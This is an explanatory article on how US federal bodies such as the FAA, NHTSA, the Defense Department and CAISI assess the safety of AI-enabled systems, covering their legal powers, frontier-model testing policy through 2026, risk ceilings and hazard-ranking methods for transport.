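# How United States federal programmes assess the safety of AI systems

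## The federal programmes and who runs them

The United States government assesses the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) through several separate programmes, each with its own legal powers. They assess AI-enabled systems, which are vehicles, weapons, devices or services with at least one component that uses machine learning or another AI method to do its task. Examples include an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera and a neural network, a driverless taxi, a drone that picks out targets, a chatbot, and the software a benefits office uses to sort claims.

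No single federal body assesses all of these systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for the aircraft, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is responsible for the taxi. Both belong to the Department of Transportation, which also runs a small advisory office, the Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence (HASS COE). The Department of Defense is responsible for the drone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers the models behind chatbots. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, writes the rules that the benefits office must follow.

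The FAA dates from 1958 and the law that NHTSA enforces from 1966, so this division of labour was in place before AI became a new kind of component in the products the two agencies regulate. General-purpose models are not part of any such product, and federal powers over them are the newest and least settled.

### What each body can do

The six bodies differ most in what they can do about a system they distrust.

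| Power | Body | Aim | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| License before use | FAA | Safe civil aircraft and flight | Title 49 of the US Code, from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 |
| Act after sale | NHTSA | Fewer deaths and injuries on the roads | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 |
| Buy or refuse | Department of Defense | Weapons that work as intended and stay under command | Title 10 of the US Code and the department's own directives |
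| Set terms for agencies' own use | OMB | Civilian agencies that adopt AI without harm to rights or safety | AI in Government Act of 2020; Advancing American AI Act of 2022 |
| Test by agreement | CAISI | Measurement of what the most capable models can do | NIST's general authority over standards, plus agreements with developers |
| Advise | HASS COE | Shared expertise on automation in every mode of transport | Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2020 |

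The FAA issues a type certificate for most civil aircraft designs, but only after the applicant has shown that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate before it flies. The FAA assesses an AI component as part of the design, just as it does a wing or an engine controller. It can later suspend a certificate or order a repair across a whole fleet.

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The agency does not approve an automated driving system before it goes on the road, unless the vehicle departs from a standard and the manufacturer needs an exemption. NHTSA's main enforcement tool is the recall, which it can order when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if nobody has been injured. But the cars are already on sale by then, and much of the agency's evidence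 comes from crashes and complaints.

The Department of Defense, which also uses the name Department of War, buys, uses and assesses its own weapons, and no civilian regulator licenses them. It can write a safety requirement into a contract, test what the contractor delivers, and reject or field it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has similar but less direct control over civilian agencies. It sets requirements for their use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions affecting rights or safety, but does no testing itself and leaves the assessment to the agencies.

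HASS COE has the widest remit in transport but the least power. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Who We Are*, Congress created it in December 2019 to help the department's agencies review, assess and validate highly automated systems. In December 2024 it had twelve specialists, most with expertise from outside the department. It does not certify or recall anything. It has influence through the agencies it helps and through events such as the two-day workshop on AI assurance in May 2024, which the department lists on the centre's home page, *Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence*. AI assurance means activities that give grounds for believing that an AI component or system has the properties expected of it, including safety.

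### The unsettled case of frontier models

CAISI relies on developers' permission to study frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include other frontier developers or provide for the public to see how the testing went.

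President Donald Trump widened the voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" based on its ability to carry out cyber operations. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

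In practice, the administration may already be going beyond the order's text. The Congressional Research Service mentions, without naming a legal basis, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford remark that a Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A journalist's aside is weak evidence of a licensing regime, and the order disclaims one. The suspension is stronger evidence that practice goes beyond the order, because a purely voluntary scheme would not let the administration require it.

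Another arrangement relies on the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 3 December the officials who lead it agreed deadlines with the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI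 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The developers will choose and hire the auditors themselves, so the audits will not be federal assessments.

Congress may yet create a regulator. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in early December 2026, none of which is law. All three would set up a new body in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest and contains no binding federal safety standards.

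### From the 2023 order to "super intelligence"

President Joe Biden came closest to setting a single federal policy on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and assigned work on AI to NIST, OMB, the Department of Transportation and many other agencies. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order and an action plan.

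The revocation ended the reporting duty, but most of the programmes continued. The FAA, NHTSA and HASS COE get their powers from statutes, which a President cannot repeal by order. The parts that depended on presidential direction changed more. OMB rewrote its rules for agencies in April 2025, and in June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

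The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a call to find and remove onerous regulations, but the plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The Congressional Research Service sees the later orders as shifting attention from AI safety (such as whether a model's behaviour fits human values) to AI security (such as protection against cyberattack).

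On 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, which directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

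Agencies have mostly adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "AI". NIST retitled its long-standing topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) within a day of the change, though the AI Risk Management Framework listed there kept its name. By November, NIST was calling the centre that tests frontier models "CAISSI" in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Elsewhere, agencies use both terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces a programme as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times.

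The order takes its definition of SI from the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so a federal page about SI may not be about superintelligence in that sense. The law firm Wiley Rein warns in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal wording may diverge from that of industry standards and state laws.

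Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition and legislative language, including possible changes to the statutory definition. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from the tracking site Inside the Suits, listed the proposal as still pending on 8 November. Eight days after the deadline, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. No draft seems to have been made public, though Kratsios could have given one to the President privately. Congress would have to approve any change to the statute, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that it will not adopt the term for AI in general.

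### The vocabulary of a safety assessment

The programmes share a working vocabulary that comes from older branches of safety engineering. The camera-guided aircraft will serve to explain it.

A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to harm. If the camera system mistakes a taxiway for the runway, that is a hazard even if the pilot notices and climbs away. **Risk** combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. For example, one fault might occur on one flight in a thousand and cause a bruise, while another occurs on one flight in a million and kills a hundred people. Few assessors would call the second fault the smaller risk, because although it is a thousand times rarer, it kills an average of one person per ten thousand flights. Exact figures are seldom available, so assessors often sort probability and severity into classes and read the risk from a grid.

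Safeguards bring risk down but rarely to nothing. What remains is the **residual risk**, and someone with authority must accept it or refuse it.

**Verification** checks that a system meets its specification, while **validation** checks that the specification meets the real need. Suppose the specification requires the camera system to find the runway in daylight from five kilometres away. Engineers can verify that with flight tests. If the airline also lands at dusk, a system that passes every test will still not meet the airline's needs, and only validation will catch the mistake. An automated system's **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including places, speeds and weather. In this example, the domain does not include dusk.

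A **safety case** combines this work into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, the top claim might be that an aircraft can land safely with a camera system at certain airports in daylight. Narrower claims about each hazard support it, and tests and analyses support those claims. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. If the use or setting changes, the case is no longer valid until someone revises it.

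### Why machine learning strains the older methods

Much of the confidence in conventional safety-critical software comes from traceability. An engineer writes a requirement, for instance that a warning must sound when fuel falls below a set level. A programmer writes code to meet it, and a tester writes a test for that code. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to the code and the code back to the requirement, and can flag as suspect any line that has no requirement behind it.

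A neural network breaks the thread. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like. Engineers instead collect images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with the correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and an optimisation program adjusts the network's numerical weights $w$ to make the average error small:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's answer for image $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The network's behaviour comes from the examples and the search for good weights. There may be millions of weights, and an engineer normally cannot point to one and name the requirement it serves. The examples partly replace the specification, so a gap in them, such as a lack of wet runways, has the same effect as a missing requirement, but nobody sees it on paper.

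The formula gives a good score for a low average, which can also mislead, because a network can reach a low average while failing badly on a rare kind of image that may be the kind that matters for safety.

Ordinary measures of test coverage are less useful for AI systems than for conventional software, where a tester can count which branches of the program have run. A typical image network performs much the same arithmetic on every picture, so testing it on one picture may run nearly all the code yet show almost nothing about how it will handle the next. Testers also cannot try every input. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, can take $256^{150{,}528}$ forms, a number with more than 360,000 digits.

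Frontier models are harder still to verify. The camera system has one task and a domain that its designers can describe, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks that its developer never listed, so an assessor does not even have a specification to verify it against.

Assessors therefore look for other evidence. Some of it is **design-time assurance**, which engineers gather while they build the system, such as checks on the training data and tests on images the network has never seen. The rest is **operation-time assurance**, which comes from checks that run while the system is in use and keep its behaviour safe. For example, a simple program might compare the camera's runway position with the one from satellite navigation and return control to the pilot when they disagree. Reviewers can trace that program line by line, unlike the network, but it will catch only the kinds of failure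 its designers thought to check for.

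## What each programme counts as safe

Federal programmes have different safety requirements, so a system can meet one programme's and fail another's. Some set a limit on how often harm may occur. Others assess whether a risk is reasonable, whether an official will accept it, or whether a model has a dangerous skill.

Suppose a company builds an obstacle detector from a camera and a neural network, and sells it for a delivery drone, a robotaxi and a military supply truck. The detector can miss a real object, or report one that isn't there and make the vehicle swerve or brake unnecessarily. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for HASS COE, classes obstacle detection for collision avoidance as safety-critical because a failure can directly harm people in and around the vehicle.

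| Body | What must hold | Kind of test | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASS COE | Risks together stay within allowable probabilities of harm | Ceiling | None |
| FAA (large aeroplanes) | Catastrophic failures are extremely improbable | Ceiling | About one in a billion per flight hour, in guidance |
| NHTSA (defects) | No unreasonable risk | Reasonableness | None |
| NHTSA (some exemptions) | Vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards | Comparison | None |
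| Department of Defense | The right official accepts the remaining risk | Acceptance | Guide figures for probability |
| NIST framework | No danger to life, health, property or environment under defined conditions | Left to the user | None |
| CAISI | Model lacks, or its developer controls, dangerous capabilities | Capability threshold | None published |

### Ceilings on the probability of harm

Yu and colleagues define safety as a determination that a system's risks satisfy requirements on the overall allowable probabilities of harm to people and property. If hazard $i$ leads to a given harm with a small probability $p_i$, the requirement is roughly

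$$\sum_i p_i \le P_{\max}$$

The white paper gives no value for $P_{\max}$, and HASS COE cannot impose one because it only advises. The detector's maker would need a figure from someone with the authority to set it. The maker would also need to know which other hazards share that allowance, since a detector that used all of it would leave none for the brakes.

For transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners and large freighters, FAA regulation section 25.1309 requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with the regulation, defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less. A failure this unlikely is not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type.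 For less severe failures, the limits are $10^{-7}$ for "hazardous" ones and $10^{-5}$ for "major" ones. These numbers appear only in the guide, which is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show compliance.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

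$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different account, in which systems caused about four accidents per 10 million hours and regulators chose a target of one to improve on that. In both accounts, regulators first set the ceiling by comparison with the accident record at the time. The FAA has kept it because safety in service has been acceptable, but warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

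Section 25.1309 does not cover a small delivery drone, so suppose the company fits its detector to a large uncrewed freighter that the FAA holds to the same rule. Say the freighter meets an obstacle in its path once in 100 flight hours, and one miss in ten ends in catastrophe. The probability $m$ that the detector misses an obstacle must then satisfy

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} \times m \le 10^{-9}, \quad \text{so} \quad m \le 10^{-6}$$

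The detector may miss at most one obstacle in a million. If a second, independent sensor misses one in a thousand, the detector could also miss one in a thousand and the pair would still meet that limit. The single-failure rule encourages designers to add a second safeguard however well the first performs. The combined figure holds only if the sensors fail independently, and Yu and colleagues warn that poor training can make several redundant models fail together.

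The word "catastrophic" also fits drones badly. The FAA defines it as two or more fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. A drone with nobody aboard can crash in a field and kill no one. Yet the FAA also tells applicants to treat any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless other guidance applies. A strict reading would hold a freighter with nobody aboard to the same standard as a passenger airliner.

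### Unreasonable risk on the road

Section 30102 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The law sets no fixed limit on risk, and courts have decided what counts as "unreasonable" case by case. NHTSA (2016) collected their rulings in enforcement guidance and explicitly applied them to self-driving vehicles.

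NHTSA first asks whether there is a defect. A component is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. That number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the total. The agency considers how often comparable components fail, how much the part matters to safe operation and how severe the harm is, and may also compare the vehicle with similar ones. Normal operation includes neglect by owners that the manufacturer could have foreseen. When the engineering cause is known, a defect can exist before anything has failed on the road.

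NHTSA then assesses future risk, which is generally unreasonable if the defect is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths. A court has held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries is too many if the hazard is grave enough, such as an engine fire. Some defects, including those that cause a loss of control, count as safety-related regardless of how few injuries NHTSA expects.

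If the robotaxi's detector sometimes misses people who are crouching, NHTSA could act on the record of failures without explaining why the network makes this mistake. This is useful because the network's mistakes are hard to explain. The factors the agency lists do not include the human driver's record, so a fleet could crash less often than people do and still have a defect that calls for a recall. However, the manufacturer has no numerical safety target to design to.

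Exemptions do involve a comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* points out that the federal standards are designed mainly around human-driven vehicles. A robotaxi without a steering wheel may therefore need an exemption. One ground for an exemption under section 30113 is that the vehicle's overall safety level at least equals that of nonexempt vehicles. Because people drive nearly all nonexempt vehicles, this comes close to a human baseline, although the clause refers to vehicles rather than drivers.

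### Risk that an official accepts

The Department of Defense has the strictest definition of safety but the most flexible test. Its *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. No truck or weapon meets that definition, so in practice a programme must reach "acceptable risk", which the designated official is willing to accept without further mitigation. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), revises the 2012 text and keeps the MIL-STD-882E designation.

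If the supply truck's detector misses a soldier, the soldier could die. One death is enough for the top severity class, which is called "catastrophic" like the FAA's top class, though the FAA requires two deaths. The programme then rates the probability. On the standard's grid, a catastrophic mishap is a high risk if its probability is "occasional", a serious risk if "remote" and a medium risk if "improbable". It is never a low risk, and it is removed from the grid only if the hazard is eliminated.

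The rating determines who must sign to accept a risk. Slides published by NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, quote a 2013 instruction under which the programme manager accepts medium and low risks, an official at programme executive officer level accepts serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive accepts high ones. A user representative must also agree to serious and high risks.

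In the standard, "improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. The verbal descriptions of the probability levels refer to the life of an item, and for a truck that runs 10,000 hours in its life, one in a million works out at $10^{-10}$ per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's ceiling. If a programme read the same figure as a probability per hour, its limit would be a thousand times looser than the FAA's. Each programme must document its own numerical definitions, and an assessor needs to see them before making any comparison.

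The department also counts only unintentional harm as a mishap, so a weapon killing its intended target is not a mishap. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* that safety engineering must also consider harm to others from a system's intended use, and that a system is not safe merely because it works as intended. The two views hardly differ for a supply truck, but they do for a weapon. A signature under MIL-STD-882E therefore cannot settle whether a weapon should be built.

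### Frameworks and dangerous capabilities

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, treats an AI system as safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The organisation using the guide defines those conditions and decides how much risk to tolerate. The detector's maker could follow it for all three vehicles and set a different risk limit for each, so a buyer learns little from a claim of compliance without seeing the limits.

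The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the announcement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI looks at whether a model can help someone mount an attack. One tool for this is DualChem, a set of test questions that the company Scale AI published in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI. DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

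A score becomes an acceptance criterion only when someone sets the level at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. The government has not published such a level. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and the framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials may have security reasons for keeping it secret, but outsiders cannot tell what result would count as failing.

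This kind of test hardly applies to the obstacle detector. The network has no knowledge of chemistry or hacking to measure, so it would pass even if it missed every pedestrian. CAISI is looking for dangerous capabilities, whereas the danger with the detector is that it works badly. Even if the company built the detector on a general-purpose model that CAISI had tested for weapons knowledge, the result would not show whether the detector misses obstacles.

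### A fixed number or a comparison with people

A fixed ceiling has practical advantages. Engineers can divide it among components, as the British regulators did. It also gives everyone the same protection, regardless of the habits of the drivers or pilots a system replaces.

The argument for comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that a person would usually be driving otherwise. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about one death in three million hours. This rate is several hundred times the FAA's ceiling for a single catastrophic failure condition, and three or four times the one in 10 million hours that British regulators allowed for all such conditions together. A regulator who applied either aviation limit to the roads could keep out a robotaxi that was twice as safe as the drivers it replaced,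 and more people would die while its makers improved it.

The result also depends on which human drivers the robotaxi is compared with. Suppose that all drivers together have ten injury crashes per 10 million miles, that sober, rested and attentive drivers have six, and that the robotaxi has eight. The robotaxi is then safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, rested and attentive one. The average includes drunk drivers, who cause real crashes and might take a robotaxi instead of driving. But if robotaxis mostly replace professional taxi drivers, comparing them with the average driver overstates their safety benefit. A fair baseline must also match the roads, the weather and the age of the cars, since people are less likely to crash in a new car with automatic braking than in an old one.

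An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A robotaxi fleet could halve injuries to passengers, who chose the ride, while raising injuries to pedestrians, who did not, and still reduce injuries overall. The drone has nobody aboard, so the people underneath bear the risk of a crash, whether or not they ordered anything. Compared with a delivery van, it moves part of the danger from road users to those people. The military truck takes a soldier out of the driver's seat, which may be worth some extra collisions on a road where ambushes are likely. Civilians beside that road may suffer the collisions, but the user representative who agrees to the risk acts for a military command.

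Machines also make different mistakes from people. Yu and colleagues observe that automated systems may do better than human operators at well-defined tasks but generally handle unexpected circumstances less well. A vehicle with a good average safety record could therefore still have a new kind of crash that an attentive driver would almost never have.

A comparison with humans works best as a minimum standard. It is sensible to refuse a robotaxi that is worse than the drivers it replaces, but being better than them is a weak reason to tolerate a known, fixable fault. NHTSA's defect test already covers such faults, and separate limits for passengers and bystanders would prevent an average from hiding a higher risk to one group. Where the existing safety record is very good, as in airline travel, comparing a system with that record is similar to setting a ceiling on risk, because a ceiling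 based on the record is itself a comparison.

### Safety, reliability and security

Yu and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns harm to people and property, from reliability, which concerns keeping the failure rate below a threshold. A detector that stops a delivery truck at every shadow may keep it from ever hitting anyone, but the truck would be useless for deliveries. A detector that runs for years without a breakdown but consistently fails to recognise wheelchairs would be reliable in the ordinary sense and still unsafe.

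Security means keeping outsiders from gaining access or control. Poor security can create a hazard, because an intruder who alters the camera feed can make a working detector miss a pedestrian. Good security does not remove other hazards, such as a detector failing at dusk.

"AI safety" is also ambiguous because it can refer to physical or non-physical harm. *The Safety of Autonomy*, an article on assuring autonomous systems, observes that attention to AI safety currently focuses on non-physical harms, such as biased decisions, and that physical harm gets less attention outside standards bodies. The federal programmes do not share an understanding of what makes the use of AI safe, and Habli argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that progress will be slow until people do.

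### What CAISI's change of name left out

The ambiguity mattered when the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025. The announcement's examples of risk all concern attacks, and it also mentions foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. It does not list unfair decisions or harm to a distressed chatbot user. The examples follow the words "such as", so other risks are not excluded, but the stated priority is national security.

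Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons, both quoted by CIO Dive: the department would use its scientific and industrial expertise to evaluate fast-developing systems and find vulnerabilities in them, and it would stop what he described as the use of national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name and saw bipartisan support for it.

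Carvao (2025) found the announcement somewhat contradictory because it promised both to uphold national security standards and to free innovators from them. A month later, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Later events support MacKenzie on testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that in May 2026 CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Carvao's worry about accountability has proved justified because by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

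The restriction to "demonstrable" risks is harder to judge. It directs a small staff towards dangers they can measure and guards against rules based on speculation. But a new kind of harm may be impossible to demonstrate until it has happened, whereas NHTSA can act on a road danger before it causes harm.

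## Finding and ranking hazards in transport systems

A safety requirement is of little use until an assessor knows which failures to measure against it. In 2023 and 2024 HASS COE, the Department of Transportation's advisory centre, held two workshops on AI assurance and published two white papers describing a procedure for finding and ranking those failures. The procedure applies to cars, trains, aircraft and the signals that direct them. Its weakest step is estimating how often a component trained on examples will fail.

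### The workshops of 2023 and 2024

The first workshop took place at the department's headquarters on 30 November 2023, a month after President Biden's executive order on AI. It was an internal meeting to help the department's agencies coordinate their work. The first white paper, U.S. DOT's *An Overview of AI Assurance for Transportation* (2024), also describes a working group for employees, with regular meetings and technical talks.

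The second workshop, on 29 and 30 May 2024, was online and open to the public. HASS COE hosted and organised it with the FAA's Senior Technical Experts Program and the department's Intelligent Transportation Systems Joint Program Office (ITS JPO). According to U.S. DOT's *AI Assurance in Transportation*, the sessions covered government AI safety programmes, research priorities, risk assessment and mitigation, data assurance, and assurance at design time and in operation. Twelve of the 26 listed speakers came from universities, including Missy Cummings of George Mason University and Chuchu Fan of MIT. Trung Pham and Srini Mandalapu came from the FAA, Guillaume Brat and Johann Schumann from NASA, and Alvaro Velasquez from the Department of Defense, whose research agency, DARPA, had invested in assuring autonomous systems.

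In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2024), a summary of his own talk, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that millions of miles of driving do not come close to proving safety, and that robot drivers will make mistakes, often the same ones people make. He also saw fundamental incompatibilities between conventional safety engineering and machine learning, and said that much of the industry had failed to adopt automotive safety standards. If he is right about the standards, HASS COE has a problem, because some of the methods it recommends come from such standards and it cannot require their use.

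Many of the same people wrote the guidance. Brat's group at NASA worked with Pham and with Huafeng Yu, lead author on both white papers, on draft guidelines for aviation. Brat, Schumann and both of Yu's co-authors on the second white paper also contributed to *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024). Agreement among these documents therefore supports the method less strongly than agreement among separate groups would.

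### From a description to a list of hazards

The procedure starts with a description of the system. Yu and colleagues ask who is responsible for it, who will use it and how, which rules govern its operation, and what physical form it takes. A moving vehicle and an airport that serves many vehicles need different safeguards and often have different owners.

The description must also state how automated the system is, because a human operator is traditionally a central safeguard. That safeguard may be weak in the highly automated transportation systems HASS COE studies. U.S. DOT's *What We Offer* describes these systems as so complex that even highly trained operators may be unable to understand them, predict them or intervene directly.

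A human driver or pilot may tire, lose concentration or intend harm, and may also be hurt in a crash. A fully automated vehicle has no operator who could be injured, but it also lacks a person who can improvise. Mixed automation, such as a car that steers itself under a driver's supervision, combines both sets of hazards and adds new ones when control passes between the machine and the driver. For example, a driver who has had almost nothing to do may have to manage an emergency within seconds. Yu and colleagues do not conclude that mixed automation is riskier overall, since the driver and the machine can also make up for each other's failures.

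The assessor then classes the role of each AI component:

- **Supporting:** the component does something unrelated to the journey, such as recommending music.
- **Functional:** it helps with the journey but not directly with safety, such as predicting traffic for route planning.
- **Safety-critical:** its task bears directly on safety, such as detecting obstacles or recognising lanes.

A component's role depends on how it is used as well as on its software. A network that counts pedestrians for a city's traffic survey has a functional role at most, but the same network is safety-critical if it triggers a car's brakes. The class determines how strict the later steps must be, but a low class does not mean that a component is safe. A poor traffic prediction can leave a vehicle stranded, and a badly designed music menu can distract the driver.

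Engineers have several established methods for the next step, listing the hazards. In functional hazard assessment, common in aviation, they consider what would happen if each function failed. In hazard analysis and risk assessment, from the car standard ISO 26262, they combine malfunctions with driving situations. In system-theoretic process analysis, they look for unsafe commands and missing feedback, so they can find hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. All three methods can produce a table like the one below. Its causes are invented for illustration, and the other columns are based on examples from Yu and colleagues.

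| Function | Possible cause | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Few night images in the training data | Vehicle hits unseen objects or avoids ones that do not exist | Crash, interrupted service |
| Localisation and mapping | Out-of-date map | Vehicle has a poor picture of its surroundings | Crash, wrong route |
| Handover to a driver | System cannot tell that the driver is asleep | Driver receives control at the wrong moment | Nobody controls the vehicle |
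| Traffic signalling | Dirt on a roadside camera | System fails to recognise vehicles | Signals send vehicles into occupied space |

Assessors normally identify hazards by drawing on experience with similar systems, but there is little such experience with new AI systems. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no way to be confident that the list of hazards is complete. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* describes two software tools that can extend the search. MIKA mines historical records for hazards, and AdaStress uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error form of machine learning, to steer simulations towards rare failures. AdaStress may find a sequence of events that no engineer considered, but only if the simulator can represent those events.

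### Ranking by probability and severity

The assessor now estimates the risk $R$ of each hazard from its probability $P$ and its severity $S$:

$$R = P \times S$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robotaxi has a camera that detects pedestrians. It encounters 10 pedestrians an hour and misses 1 in 10,000, so it misses one every 1,000 hours. It also brakes when nothing is in its way once every 100 hours. Both errors are measured over time, so $P$ here is a rate per hour.

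| Hazard | $P$ per hour | $S$ on a 1–5 scale | $R$ | $S$ by expected harm | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Needless braking | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Needless braking is the greater risk on the five-point scale. But if the assessor judges that a missed pedestrian does, on average, a thousand times as much harm as needless braking, the missed pedestrian becomes the greater risk by a factor of 100. A five-point scale ranks severities but does not measure how far apart they are, so multiplying by its numbers can reverse a ranking. An assessor should find out what the severity numbers mean before interpreting a risk score.

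Industries use different formulas to rank hazards. The car industry's integrity levels combine the severity of the harm, how often the dangerous situation arises (exposure), and whether people can still avoid the harm (controllability). A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has much less controllability than an ordinary car.

Yu and colleagues recommend ranking individual hazards so that engineers know which to tackle first, and checking the total against the system's overall requirement.

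### Reducing the risk

Mitigation can begin with the whole system, for example by giving the AI an easier task so that it fails less often. A self-driving car might be kept on highways, or an aircraft on routes where its developers have collected training data. If the robotaxi encounters one pedestrian every ten hours on highways, its misses fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 an hour with no change to the detector. This assumes that the detector works as well there, although its training data may include few pedestrians on highways. A collision at highway speed is also more likely to be fatal.

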